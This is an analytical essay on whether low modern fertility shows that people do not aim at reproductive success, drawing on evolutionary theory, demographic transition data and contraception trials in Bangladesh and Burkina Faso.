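# Low Fertility and Other Modern Reproductive Failures as Evidence about Human Goals

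## What would it mean for people to pursue reproductive success?

Low fertility in modern societies is a long-standing puzzle in the evolutionary study of human behaviour. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and it shaped humans as it did every other species. Yet most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could raise, and they use contraception to limit the number. Few men donate sperm, although a donor can father children whom other people will bring up. Some people spend years and large sums on medical treatment to have one child who is genetically their own.

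These facts have led biologists, anthropologists and demographers to very different conclusions about what people want. Their dispute rests on the more general question of whether an intelligent creature that can understand what selection favoured in its ancestors will come to pursue that thing itself. Any answer has to specify what "pursuing reproductive success" means, because the phrase can mean several quite different things.

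### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread or disappear according to how well the individuals that carry them reproduce. Sear (2015), in *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility*, gives three conditions for it: the trait is heritable, individuals vary in it, and this variation is associated with differences in reproductive success. Suppose that some rabbits in a cold valley have thicker fur, that their young tend to have thicker fur too, and that thick-furred rabbits have more young that survive the winter. Thick fur will then become more common with each generation, without the rabbits having to want anything.

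An individual's fitness is the representation of its genes in later generations, relative to the rest of the population. Researchers who study people seldom have the data to measure that, so they usually count a person's children who survive to adulthood and call this number reproductive success. A woman who has nine children, four of whom survive to adulthood, has a reproductive success of four.

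People can spread their genes by helping relatives reproduce as well as by having children, because they share genes with brothers, sisters, nieces and cousins. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton combined both routes in one measure, inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a full sibling's child carries a quarter on average. Nieces and nephews who would have survived anyway don't count, but a man who saves the lives of two of his sister's children has done as much for his genes as if he had raised one more child of his own.

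How many offspring an animal has depends partly on luck. Lightning can kill even the best-built rabbit before it breeds. The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, therefore follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, meaning the average number of offspring that animals of a given kind produce. Similarly, a pattern across millions of people, most of whom made a choice about having children, is much better evidence about human goals than one person's childlessness, which may be due to luck.

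### Three claims

The mildest claim about people and reproductive success is that their behaviour happens to produce many descendants. A bolder claim is that it produces as many descendants as their options allow, which would make them fitness maximisers. A third is that people have fitness as an aim, so that they want to spread their genes and choose other things as a means to that end.

Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the rest are false. Symons reports a remark by the anthropologist John Tooby that people since the invention of agriculture cannot have behaved too badly by evolutionary standards, because there are now so many more of them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether people maximise their reproductive success. A population in which every couple raises three children grows by half in each generation, even if every couple could have raised six.

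Maximising reproductive success does not require aiming at it either. Sear points out that other species do it without conscious thought, and that evolutionary researchers who write of reproductive "strategies" do not mean conscious ones. A person can also aim at fitness, or something close to it, and fail, as when a sterile king wants heirs above all else but has no children.

Researchers therefore cannot establish what people want by counting their children, though they have often reasoned as if they could. One of Symons's examples is a 1988 study by John and Stamati Crook of Tibetan polyandry, the marriage of one woman to several men. The Crooks predicted from Darwinism that people try, "consciously or unconsciously", to optimise their reproductive success, and then compared the numbers of offspring of people who did and did not marry in this way. Symons objects that they could not have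 learned anything about the mind from the result, because they would hardly have concluded from the opposite result that people lack a disposition to learn adaptively. He also points out that people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably leave more children than those who do not, but nobody would infer that they do it for the sake of their descendants rather than from fear of being hit.

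### Why a desire evolved and what the desire is for

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation for a behaviour. Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, describes the "ultimate" explanation as the reason the behaviour maximises fitness, and the "proximate" one as the cues and bodily conditions that bring it about. The two are compatible, and a full account needs both, but it is a mistake to treat the ultimate explanation as a hidden motive.

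Hunger evolved because ancestors who looked for food when they ran short of energy survived to have children, but a hungry person just wants to eat. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, someone with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. People's tastes don't adjust this way. The liking for sugar and fat suited a world in which both were scarce, and it persists where both are cheap.

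Sexual desire works the same way. It evolved because sex led to children for nearly all of human history, but it is a desire for sex, often with one particular person, and a couple using a condom can satisfy it completely. Quillette's *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (2025), a memorial essay on Symons, observes that contraception does not dampen desire and that sperm banks have no trouble with men smuggling in extra deposits.

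One way to tell whether people want something only as a means is to see whether they still want it after learning that it will not achieve the end. A traveller who wants to reach Paris loses interest in a train on learning that it goes to Lyon. But a drink still tastes sweet to someone who learns that it has no calories, and most people do not lose interest in sex on learning that their partner is on the pill. If people wanted sweetness and sex only as means of leaving descendants, this news ought to matter a great deal to them.

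Symons, Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made this distinction the basis of a general view of the mind. In their view, selection built many proxy drives rather than a general wish for fitness. Proxy drives are evolved desires, such as those for sex, status or the care of infants, that raised fitness in past environments. Symons argues that a general wish for fitness could not work anyway, because a mind with only the rule "maximise your offspring" would be like a chess program with only the rule "win", an analogy he borrows from his opponent Paul Turke. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that the contrary view comes from confusing two processes: selection, which tends to increase fitness, and the goal-seeking machinery in some minds. Because the two look alike, people credit the organism with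 a goal that belongs, at most metaphorically, to evolution.

The chess comparison proves less than Symons wants it to. It is a good argument that a chess program needs more than the wish to win. But human players do want to win, and they combine that wish with openings and tactics that guide their moves. The analogy doesn't rule out a person who has all the ordinary drives and also wants as many descendants as possible, and plans accordingly. Turke's proposal leaves room for something like this, since he holds that consciousness evolved to imagine scenarios and so to deal with the new social situations that culture keeps producing. Mace is also closer to the maximising view than Symons is. She holds that a desire to produce and rear genetic offspring underlies people's decisions about mates, births and parental care, and that cultural rules guide them on how best to fulfil it in a given society.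 The argument from design makes it unlikely that a general wish for fitness is a standard part of human psychology, but only observation can show how many people have one.

### What a clear failure requires

Symons observes that people in industrial societies typically reproduce far below their potential, and that they do so knowingly. They can see that some couples of ordinary means, much like themselves, have very large families, but few choose to copy them.

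Low reproduction is a clear failure to maximise fitness only when a person passes up an option that was feasible, that they knew about, that required little sacrifice, and that would have left them more descendants. An infertile woman with no access to treatment has not passed up such an option, and neither has a man who cannot find a partner, although he may have made mistakes earlier.

People's failure to maximise their fitness is evidence about what they want only if they knowingly declined an option that would have raised it. Someone who unknowingly takes a drug that damages fertility has failed to maximise, but a person whose only aim was fitness could have made the same mistake, so we can't infer anything about motives from it.

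The condition about sacrifice is subtler. A strict fitness maximiser would value money, sleep and comfort only as far as they affected the number of its descendants, so even a great sacrifice would be no excuse. Real people want many things at once, so the less they would have to give up for an option, the less they can care about having descendants if they still decline it. A couple who decline a fourth child because they would lose their house may still care quite a lot about having descendants. If they decline an option that would take only an afternoon, they cannot care very much.

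A case that Symons takes from Robert Bailey's 1985 dissertation shows how much these conditions exclude. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in Congo, about half of the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco and cannabis, which obviously damaged their health. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for twelve hours' supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with more goods were more likely to obtain wives. The habit looks disastrous for fitness, and perhaps it was, but the loss of descendants is inferred from two correlations. The smokers also may not have known of it, and giving up a drug habit is hard. The case is excellent evidence of a drive that misfires in a new environment, but poor evidence that people knowingly turn down descendants.

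If all four conditions hold, the person is not maximising fitness in that choice, and fitness cannot be their overriding aim. They could still have a weaker wish for descendants, as one aim among many. The finding is also consistent with the claim that human behaviour has, on the whole, produced a great many people.

### Why more births can mean fewer descendants

The hardest condition to check is that the neglected option would have left more descendants. Having as many births as possible is usually a bad way to achieve this. Biologists call an imaginary creature that reproduces at the maximum rate a "Darwinian demon". Mace explains that it would not succeed in the real world because each birth depletes the mother and siblings compete for what their parents can provide. If a woman has ten closely spaced children and three survive, while her neighbour has six at longer intervals and five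 survive, the neighbour has the higher reproductive success.

Darwin already recognized checks on ever-rising fertility in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in a passage that Low (2024) quotes in *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography*. The checks he names are the extra effort and risk for the parents, and the danger that very numerous young will be smaller, weaker or less well fed.

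These checks are hard to see in a simple comparison of families. Low gives the example of beetles. A female of a given size must choose between many small eggs and fewer large ones, but a very large female can lay many very large eggs. Someone who compared beetles without measuring the mothers might conclude that there was no trade-off. Human parents also differ in their resources, so one couple's raising eight healthy children does not prove that the couple next door could have.

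A count of births also misses the help people give their relatives. A woman past menopause has no more births, but she can still raise her inclusive fitness by helping her daughters. Mace reports considerable evidence that grandmothers do this, including her own group's work in rural Gambia, and says that maternal grandmothers' benefit to their grandchildren's survival is especially clear across a wide range of societies. Models disagree about whether the effect is large enough to explain why menopause evolved, but either way, an older woman's lack of further births is not in itself a failure.

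### Counting descendants over generations

Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake in family size. Take one copy of one gene that a person carries. Each child has a one-half chance of receiving it, so a person with n surviving children passes on n/2 copies on average. If each of those children also has n surviving children, the expected number of copies in the next generation is n/2 times n/2. After g generations it is

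(n/2)^g

This is the person's expected genetic contribution. Over time, it stays at one if n = 2, shrinks towards zero if n is below two, and grows without limit if n is above two.

| Surviving children per person (n) | Descendants in the third generation | Expected contribution after 3 generations | Expected contribution after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
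| 4 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |

After three generations, the line with four children each has 64 times the expected contribution of the line with one. These figures rest on the strong assumption that every descendant has as many children as the founder. If instead the founder has n children and all later descendants have two, the contribution stays at n/2, which is half a copy for a family of one, one copy for a family of two and two copies for a family of four. Going from two children to four then doubles the contribution only once, rather than in every generation.

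Fitness is also relative. If people in a population have m surviving children on average, the total number of gene copies grows by a factor of m/2 each generation, so the share held by a line with n surviving children per person changes by a factor of (n/m)^g over g generations. When the average is four, a line with four children per person keeps the same share, while a line with two falls to an eighth of its original share after three generations.

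The number of children a person has affects their genetic contribution many generations later. *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* (Young, Chesterton and colleagues, 2023) used genealogies from two places in Switzerland to estimate the expected genetic contributions of 2,230 people about ten generations after their births, and found that lifetime reproductive success still affected those contributions. But the number of children is an imperfect guide to long-term contribution, because children differ in how well they reproduce. A parent whose two children each have three surviving children has six grandchildren and an expected contribution of one and a half, while a parent whose four children each have one has four grandchildren and an expected contribution of one.

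*The legacy of privilege* reports that in spotted hyenas, whose offspring inherit social advantages, the number of grandoffspring predicts an individual's contribution to later generations better than the number of offspring does. The pedigree it used included 239 females and 167 males. Only counts of grandchildren and later descendants can show whether small human families gain in the same way, by trading the quantity of children for their quality.

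## How far has fertility fallen, and how did it happen?

Few records let researchers count people's grandchildren, so studies of low fertility rely mostly on the births women have in a given year. Demographers summarise these in the total fertility rate, the average number of children women would have if they lived through their childbearing years with the current birth rate at each age. They divide the year's births to women of each age from 15 to 49 by the number of women of that age, then add up the results. If women average 0.05 births a year at each age in their twenties, 0.08 at each age in their thirties and none at other ages, the total fertility rate is 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.3. Because the rate combines women of different ages in a single year, it doesn't track the births of any actual woman over her life.

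Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation just replaces the last. This requires the average woman to have one daughter who lives to childbearing age. About 106 boys are usually born for every 100 girls, so it takes an average of 2.06 births to have one girl. If 98% of girls survive to childbearing age, replacement is 2.06/0.98, or about 2.1. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* calculates the world figure as 2.08/0.94, or 2.21. It is higher because more girls die young in poor countries and because some countries have an unusual surplus of boys, often through selective abortion.

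Replacement fertility is much higher where many children die. Before industrialisation, up to half of all children died before age five, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), a Polish news article. If only half of girls live to have children, women need more than four births each to keep the population level. When more children survive, births can therefore fall without lowering reproductive success.

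### Deaths fell first

The demographic transition is the change in a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, the population grows while birth rates stay high, and then birth rates fall too. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) date these stages with data from 186 countries over more than 250 years. For each country, they fit a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau to yearly births per 1,000 people, and do the same for deaths, choosing the start and end dates of each decline that fit best. Crude birth rates depend partly on how many people are of childbearing age, but the data go back much further than data on total fertility rates.

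In Denmark, an early case, the death rate began to fall in 1834, but the birth rate held steady until 1886. Over those 52 years, yearly deaths fell by about 6 per 1,000 people, which added 0.6 percentage points to annual population growth. The birth rate then fell by about 19 per 1,000 over the next 97 years. As one country after another went through the same stages, world population growth rose to more than 2% a year in the early 1960s. It is now below 1%.

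Later transitions have been much faster. Brazil's birth rate fell by about 31 per 1,000 between 1956 and 2010, nearly three times Denmark's pace. Mexican women could expect seven children each in 1970 and about two by 2014, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. South Korea's total fertility rate was about 4.5 in 1970 and fell below replacement in 1983 and below one in 2018. It reached its low of 0.72 in 2023, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026).

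Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that fertility transitions that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average, while those that began between 1960 and 1990 took about 35. The average for those that began after 1990 is about ten years, but this understates their length because only the fastest have had time to finish. The economists also measure how steeply fertility fell, which lets them include unfinished transitions. Later declines are steeper, even after adjusting for a country's income when its decline began.

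Income per person alone explains very little of when a country's births start to fall (a pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, of 0.08). Adding the number of countries whose fertility had already begun to fall raises this to 0.36, and the strongest influence comes from countries that are close both geographically and in language. Small families seem to have spread partly as customs do, from people to their neighbours. But the result does not prove that couples copied one another, because neighbouring countries with similar languages also tend to get schools, clinics and factories at similar times, and information about birth control spreads between them too.

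### Two paths down

Falling births could simply have offset falling deaths, leaving couples with about as many surviving children as before. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, provides a way to see how far this was so. Itao plotted birth rates against life expectancy at birth for 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. The next step was to divide the years into periods, fit a curve to each, and look for the smallest number of periods that described the data well. Two were enough, with a break around 1950:

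- before 1950: birth rate × life expectancy ≈ 1,300
- after 1950: birth rate × exp(life expectancy/17) ≈ 1,316

The birth rate here is the number of births per 1,000 people per year. In a population of constant size where people live 50 years on average, one person in 50 dies each year and one baby replaces them, so the birth rate is 20. Birth rate times life expectancy is then 1,000. On the first path the product stays near 1,300, so births stay about 30% above the number needed to keep the population constant, and the population grows by roughly 1% a year. On the second path, each extra year of life expectancy goes with a birth rate nearly 6% lower.

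| Life expectancy | Birth rate on the first path | Birth rate on the second path | Birth rate for a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.7 | 38.6 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| 80 | 16.3 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

The second path starts well above the first, but it drops below the level that keeps a population constant when life expectancy reaches about 79. Sweden and Italy moved down the first path until life expectancy reached about 70, then switched to the second. Iran and Kenya were close to the second path from the start of their fertility decline. Myanmar followed the first path about a century after the West.

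These curves are a good summary, though the tests behind them are easier to pass than they look. Together with a flat line for countries where births had not yet begun to fall, they account for 89% of the variation in birth rates. But Itao assigns each observation to whichever of the three lines is nearest, which is bound to improve the fit. In a second test, the curves fit the real data far better than randomly shuffled birth rates, but any reasonable downward curve would pass that test, since everyone agrees that births fall as people live longer. Curves fitted to some countries also described others that Itao had left out, which is stronger evidence.

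The two paths provide different evidence about what people want. On the first, births fell but the population kept growing, so people still had more than enough surviving children to replace themselves. The long first stage of Sweden's decline is therefore poor evidence that Swedes were turning down descendants. The second path is puzzling because births keep falling long after nearly all children survive.

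Itao also offers a model of why countries switch. In it, households choose how many children to have and how much schooling to pay for, with the aim of maximising their children's total economic output. When lives are short, schooling isn't worthwhile, so households have as many children as they can afford. Above a certain life expectancy, schooling suddenly becomes worthwhile, and family size falls as lives get longer. A household in the same model that wanted only as many children as possible would never pay for any schooling. Maximising children's total output is therefore one goal that would produce the second path, but Itao assumes this goal and does not test whether real parents have it.

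### Far below replacement

In many countries fertility has kept falling, although demographers long assumed it would settle near replacement once the demographic transition was over. Some of the lowest rates are now in middle-income countries. The figures below for Thailand, Colombia, Iran, Mexico and Tunisia come from Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, South Korea's from The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and Singapore's from Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The rates for the United States and the European Union are official figures from slightly earlier years, and China's is a rough estimate. The last column divides each rate by 2.1.

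| Place | Year | Total fertility rate | Size of the next generation relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2025 | 0.80 | 38% |
| Thailand | 2025 | 0.87 | 41% |
| Singapore | 2025 | 0.87 | 41% |
| China | 2025 | about 0.93 | 44% |
| Colombia | 2025 | 1.01 | 48% |
| Iran | 2025 | 1.35 | 64% |
| European Union | 2023 | 1.38 | 66% |
| Tunisia | 2024 | 1.45 | 69% |
| Mexico | 2025 | 1.51 | 72% |
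| United States | 2024 | about 1.6 | 76% |

At South Korea's rate of 0.8, a generation of 1,000 people has about 381 children, 145 grandchildren and 55 great-grandchildren, if nobody moves in or out and the rate never changes. At a rate of 1.8, the same 1,000 people would have about 630 great-grandchildren. South Korea's population will not shrink as quickly as its generations do, because several generations are alive at once.

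Fitness is relative, so a family line with two surviving children per person in a population that averages 0.8 multiplies its share of the population by 2.5 each generation.

### Has the whole world fallen below replacement?

The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) puts world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and reports that more than half of all countries are below 2.1. In *Terra Incognita*, a paper circulated in August 2026, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that world fertility has probably now fallen below replacement, which they put at about 2.20. They start from the United Nations' figure of 2.23 for 2026, which rests on an estimated 132.5 million births. As Qazinform explains, they think this estimate misses recent declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. After adjusting it for the latest registered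 births, they conclude that the true rate is at most 2.19.

The two economists have good reason to think that the United Nations figure is too high. They compared the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries that have more than a million people and nearly complete records. Aris reports that these countries registered about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The gap was proportionally larger in Colombia, which counted 510,000 births against an estimate of 705,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*. Subtracting 1.65 million births from the world total would by itself lower the rate from 2.23 to about 2.20, so countries with good records could account for most of the correction.

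The crossing itself is much less certain. Other estimates of world fertility differ by far more than the gap between 2.19 and 2.20. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists figures of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. It also cites a finding that civil registration of births was only 77% complete across 194 countries, so demographers have to estimate many births from surveys and censuses. Replacement fertility is also an estimate, because it depends on how many girls die young. In an earlier interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde named 2023 as the likely year of the crossing.

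Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge that measurement error could account for the difference, but they care more about the trend. They split the fertility of 236 countries and territories since 1950 into a component that all countries share and a separate trend for each one. The shared component peaked in 1978. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the separate trends point downwards, and none of these is levelling off. Fertility in the average country falls by 0.062 births per woman each year, or one birth per woman every sixteen years.

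Even if they are right about the crossing, the world's population will keep growing for some time, because the large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children and older people are living longer. The two economists expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, nearly three decades earlier than the United Nations projects.

They conclude that none of the usual explanations can account for such a broad decline. Their own suggestion, which they call speculative, is that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. For the study of human goals, the large fall in fertility in Thailand, Colombia and Tunisia matters much more than whether the world average is 2.19 or 2.23, because explanations based on the comforts or values of rich Western countries cannot account for it.

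### Fewer large families and more childlessness

A fall in the average does not require everyone to want a smaller family. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick illustrate this with 100 imaginary women, in an example that Chip.pl recounts. At first they average 1.8 children. Then the number without children rises from 15 to 26, another 13 women join those with one child, and families of four disappear. The average drops to 1.3, although three-quarters of the women behave as before. If the new average is exactly 1.3, the numbers must be these:

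| Number of children | Women at first | Women afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

The women have 50 fewer children in all: 11 fewer first births, 24 second births, 10 third births and 5 fourth births. In this example, stopping at one child lowers the average more than childlessness does. The numbers are illustrative, and the balance differs between countries.

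Childlessness has become more common. Among women born in 1968, 10% in South Korea, 13% in the United States and 14% in Sweden never had a child. Final figures for younger women are not yet known, so Baudin, de la Croix and Gobbi (2026), in *The Economics of Childlessness*, calculate a yearly rate on the same principle as the total fertility rate. They multiply together the probabilities, at each age, that a childless woman goes another year without a first birth. The result is the chance that a woman would stay childless for life if that year's conditions lasted throughout her life. In 2023 it was 45% in South Korea and 24% in the United States, and in 2024 it was 25% in Sweden.

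### How delay lowers the yearly rate

These yearly figures don't predict how many children women will eventually have, because they count a woman who is waiting the same as a woman who will never have a child. Suppose every woman has two children, but each year women have them a tenth of a year later than women did the year before. Births that would have filled ten years now spread over about eleven. The yearly total fertility rate drops to about 1.8 while the delay keeps growing and returns to two when it stops, even though every woman still has two children.

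Demographers call this a tempo effect. A common correction, which John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed in 1998, divides the yearly rate by one minus the annual rise in mothers' average age at childbirth. In the example, this gives 1.8/(1 − 0.1) = 2. In *Falling global fertility, how far and how fast?*, Vistesen mentions an alternative that follows women from one birth to the next.

Postponement probably explains part of South Korea's low fertility. The average age of women giving birth there reached 33.8 in 2025. The total fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025. KIHASA, a Korean research institute, cites research that attributes the rise in births in 2024 to a growing number of women in their early thirties, and perhaps to couples catching up on marriages and births they had put off during the pandemic.

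But delay cannot explain most of the decline. A tempo effect lasts only while the average age at birth keeps rising, and women cannot put off births forever. For the correction above to raise a rate of 0.8 to 2.1, that average would have to rise by more than seven months every year. Some postponed births never happen, because a woman who waits until her late thirties may no longer be able to conceive, or may have separated from her partner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect delayed births to bring only a slight recovery.

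Many people also reach their thirties without a partner. Baudin and colleagues report that 92% of South Korean women aged 25 to 39 were married or living with a partner in 1970, but only 57% in 2020. The share fell in all eleven countries they compare, and in the United States it dropped from 84% to 66%. Since most first births still happen within stable couples, childlessness has risen partly because fewer people form couples, rather than because couples decide against children.

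Baudin and colleagues distinguish several causes of childlessness, including infertility, poverty, the lack of a suitable partner and the attraction of other opportunities. Only some of these involve knowingly declining to have a child, but national figures don't distinguish between them. We can tell from a total fertility rate of 0.8 that a population's reproductive success is very low, but not how many people could have had more children and chose not to.

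## Did contraception cause the fall, and how many children do people want?

Perhaps the most familiar evolutionary explanation of low fertility is that the evolved desire for sex led people to have children until modern contraceptives let them have sex without conceiving. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, attributes this view to many evolutionary psychologists, who regard low fertility as a mismatch, meaning that an evolved trait lowers fitness because the environment has changed. She adds that almost no theoretical work on fertility decline takes this perspective.

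People want sex for its own sake, but they don't have children only as a by-product of it. If they did, births should have stayed high until modern contraceptives arrived and then collapsed wherever people could get them cheaply, but neither happened.

### European births fell before the pill

The first contraceptive pill, Enovid, went on sale around 1960. By then, birth rates in much of Europe had been falling for generations. Denmark's began to fall in 1886, and France's began earlier.

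European birth rates were fairly low even before these declines. Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, reports that around 1800 Norway had about 27 births a year per 1,000 people, Sweden 29 and Denmark 30. In 1990, Nigeria had 43, Bolivia 36 and India 30. These are crude birth rates, so the comparison is rough. European rates were low partly because people married late. A woman who marries at 26 rather than 18 loses eight of her most fertile years. But late marriage is weak evidence that people wanted small families, because couples may have waited until they could afford a home.

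Couples who limited births within marriage relied largely on withdrawal and abstinence, both of which reduced their sexual pleasure. If sex had been all they wanted, they would have had no reason to use these methods, so they must also have cared about how many children they had.

Withdrawal needs no technology, and Pritchett points out that people have known of it since at least the time of Onan, in the Book of Genesis. Yet in surveys from around 1990, only 51% of women in Kenya knew of withdrawal, while 91% knew of the pill. Pritchett thinks so few knew of such an easily discovered method because few were looking for ways to limit births. It could equally be that people have to learn even simple methods from someone else.

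Modern contraceptives may still have sped up the decline. They are more reliable than withdrawal, and the steeper of Itao's two paths begins around 1950, not long before the pill. To find out how much contraceptives contributed, researchers have to separate the number of children people want from their ability to avoid having more.

### Do women have the number of children they want?

Pritchett tried to do this with household surveys from developing countries, using three measures of desired fertility:

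- The average ideal number of children is the number women say they would choose if they could start again.
- The desired total fertility rate is the usual rate recalculated without births beyond each woman's stated desired family size.
- The wanted total fertility rate relies on whether women want another child in the future, and estimates from this how many recent births they wanted.

Pritchett concluded that women in high-fertility countries have many children mainly because they want many, and that access to contraception could explain at most a tenth of the differences in fertility between countries. Across 57 observations, the desired fertility rate accounted for 92% of the variation in the actual rate, and each extra desired child was associated with 0.93 extra births. In Cameroon in 1978, for example, the total fertility rate was 6.4 and the desired rate was 6.1. In Sri Lanka in 1987,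 the figures were 2.6 and 2.2.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the desired rate is calculated by subtracting excess births from women's actual births. If a country has six births per woman and one in ten is excess, its desired rate is 5.4. As long as women want most of their births, the two rates will rise and fall together almost automatically. The relationship is still strong when measured with the average ideal number of children, which isn't calculated from actual births and accounted for 65% of the variation. *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility* (Bongaarts 2021) uses newer surveys from 54 countries and finds that desired family size accounts for 80%.

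Stated ideals can also be biased because parents may not like to admit that they did not want one of their children, so a woman with six may say that six is ideal. To avoid this, Pritchett looked at the share of women with four living children who wanted no more, since a mother can say this without implying that any of her children was unwanted. The share was 3% in Cameroon and 89% in Colombia. When he used only the part of each country's desired fertility that this share could predict, the relationship with actual fertility hardly changed. Miller and Babiarz (2016), in *Family Planning Program Effects*, object that women may still consider the difficulty of avoiding births, including arguments with their husbands, when they answer.

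Bongaarts's main criticism is that a comparison of countries at one time is a poor guide to how any of them changes. He compared the oldest and latest surveys in each of his 54 countries, on average from 1996 and 2014, and divided the fall in births per woman into wanted and unwanted births:

| Region | Fall in total fertility rate | Fall in wanted births | Fall in unwanted births |
|---|---|---|---|
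| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Asia, Latin America and North Africa | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| All 54 countries | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A drop in unwanted births accounts for 40% of the overall decline, but only 14% of the decline in sub-Saharan Africa. Bongaarts has a good explanation for the difference. Where women want very large families, they spend nearly all their fertile years having children they want, which leaves little time for unwanted births. A woman who wants two children and has them by the age of 30 could conceive a third by accident for another ten years or more. Contraception therefore matters more as people come to want fewer children.

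### The Matlab programme

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of contraception directly began in October 1977 in Matlab, a rural region of Bangladesh. In half of the region, trained local women visited every married woman of childbearing age once a fortnight. They offered free pills, condoms, injections and intrauterine devices, and discussed family planning and side effects. The other half received only the usual government services. Pritchett reports that contraceptive use in the programme villages rose from 7% to 33% within 18 months. By 1980 their total fertility rate was 5.1, compared with 6.7 in the other half.

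According to Barham, Champion and colleagues (2021), in *Thirty-five years later*, the organisers put the programme in one continuous block of villages to stop its effects from spilling over, although Miller and Babiarz describe the villages as randomly assigned. The two areas had similar fertility beforehand, so the comparison is credible, though less secure than a random one. Barham and colleagues followed 1,820 women until 2012, by which time nearly all had finished having children. The last column below adjusts for differences between the women's backgrounds.

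| Women born | Births per woman, programme area | Births per woman, comparison area | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1949 | 6.66 | 7.20 | −0.52 |
| 1950–1961 | 4.95 | 5.72 | −0.67 |
| 1962–1973 | 3.51 | 4.30 | −0.50 |

The programme therefore prevented a little over half a birth per woman. Fertility fell by much more than this in the comparison area, which did not get the same services until 1989. Women there who were born in the 1950s had about 1.5 fewer births than those born a decade or so earlier. Between 1975 and 1990, the family size that women called ideal fell by 1.3 children in both areas, from 4.4 to 3.1 in one and from 4.5 to 3.2 in the other. Easy access to contraception seems to have helped women have smaller families without changing how many children they wanted.

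It is also hard to say how much of the effect was due to contraceptives alone. In an earlier trial in Matlab, begun in 1975, workers only delivered free pills and condoms to people's doors. In its second year, fertility was 1.8% higher in the villages with deliveries than in those without. The later programme offered more methods and far more personal support, at a cost of about $180 per birth prevented, more than a year's average income in Bangladesh. From 1982 it also provided health care for mothers and children. Barham and colleagues find that, for the two younger groups of women, the difference in surviving children was considerably smaller than the difference in births, because more children in the programme area survived. The programme therefore lowered reproductive success by less than the table suggests.

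### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of price in a much cleaner experiment, reported in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*. They recruited 14,545 households, each with a married woman aged 17 to 35, in 499 villages served by 100 health centres in rural Burkina Faso. Women in the areas of 50 randomly chosen centres received vouchers that made contraception free for three years, while the other women received vouchers for a 10% discount. An implant, the most popular method, cost about $5 to insert, and half of the rural population lived on $250 a year or less.

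In Burkina Faso, free contraception had no detectable effect on births. About 62% of women gave birth during the three years, and the results rule out a reduction of more than 4.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. Women with the free vouchers were 20% more likely to redeem them, but most of those who did would have used contraception anyway. J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* reports no effect even among women who had said they could not afford contraception.

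The most likely reason is that most of these women wanted more children. At the start, 92% wanted another child and 35% wanted one within two years. On average, they had been pregnant 3.5 times and wanted six children in total.

The economists also tested whether mistaken beliefs were keeping family size high. Parents who expect to lose children may have extra births as insurance, and people in these villages thought about 20% of children would die before the age of five, when the true figure was around 10%. The economists told some randomly chosen households the true rate. Some villages held public debates about family size, or watched a film on the subject, and then voted on the arguments. None of this lowered births, with or without free contraception. But none of it changed people's beliefs either, so the trial cannot show what would happen if they came to expect fewer deaths.

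The result has other limits. About 31% of the women already used modern contraception, so the trial shows the effect of making it free, not of introducing it where nobody has it. Three years is also too short to measure lifetime fertility, and a woman of 28 who wants six children may want contraception much more at 38. Fear could also contribute to the low demand, as Bau, Henning and colleagues (2026) suggest that many women in sub-Saharan Africa avoid contraceptives because they believe these cause infertility. If so, some women who avoid contraception do not want a baby now but want to be able to have one later.

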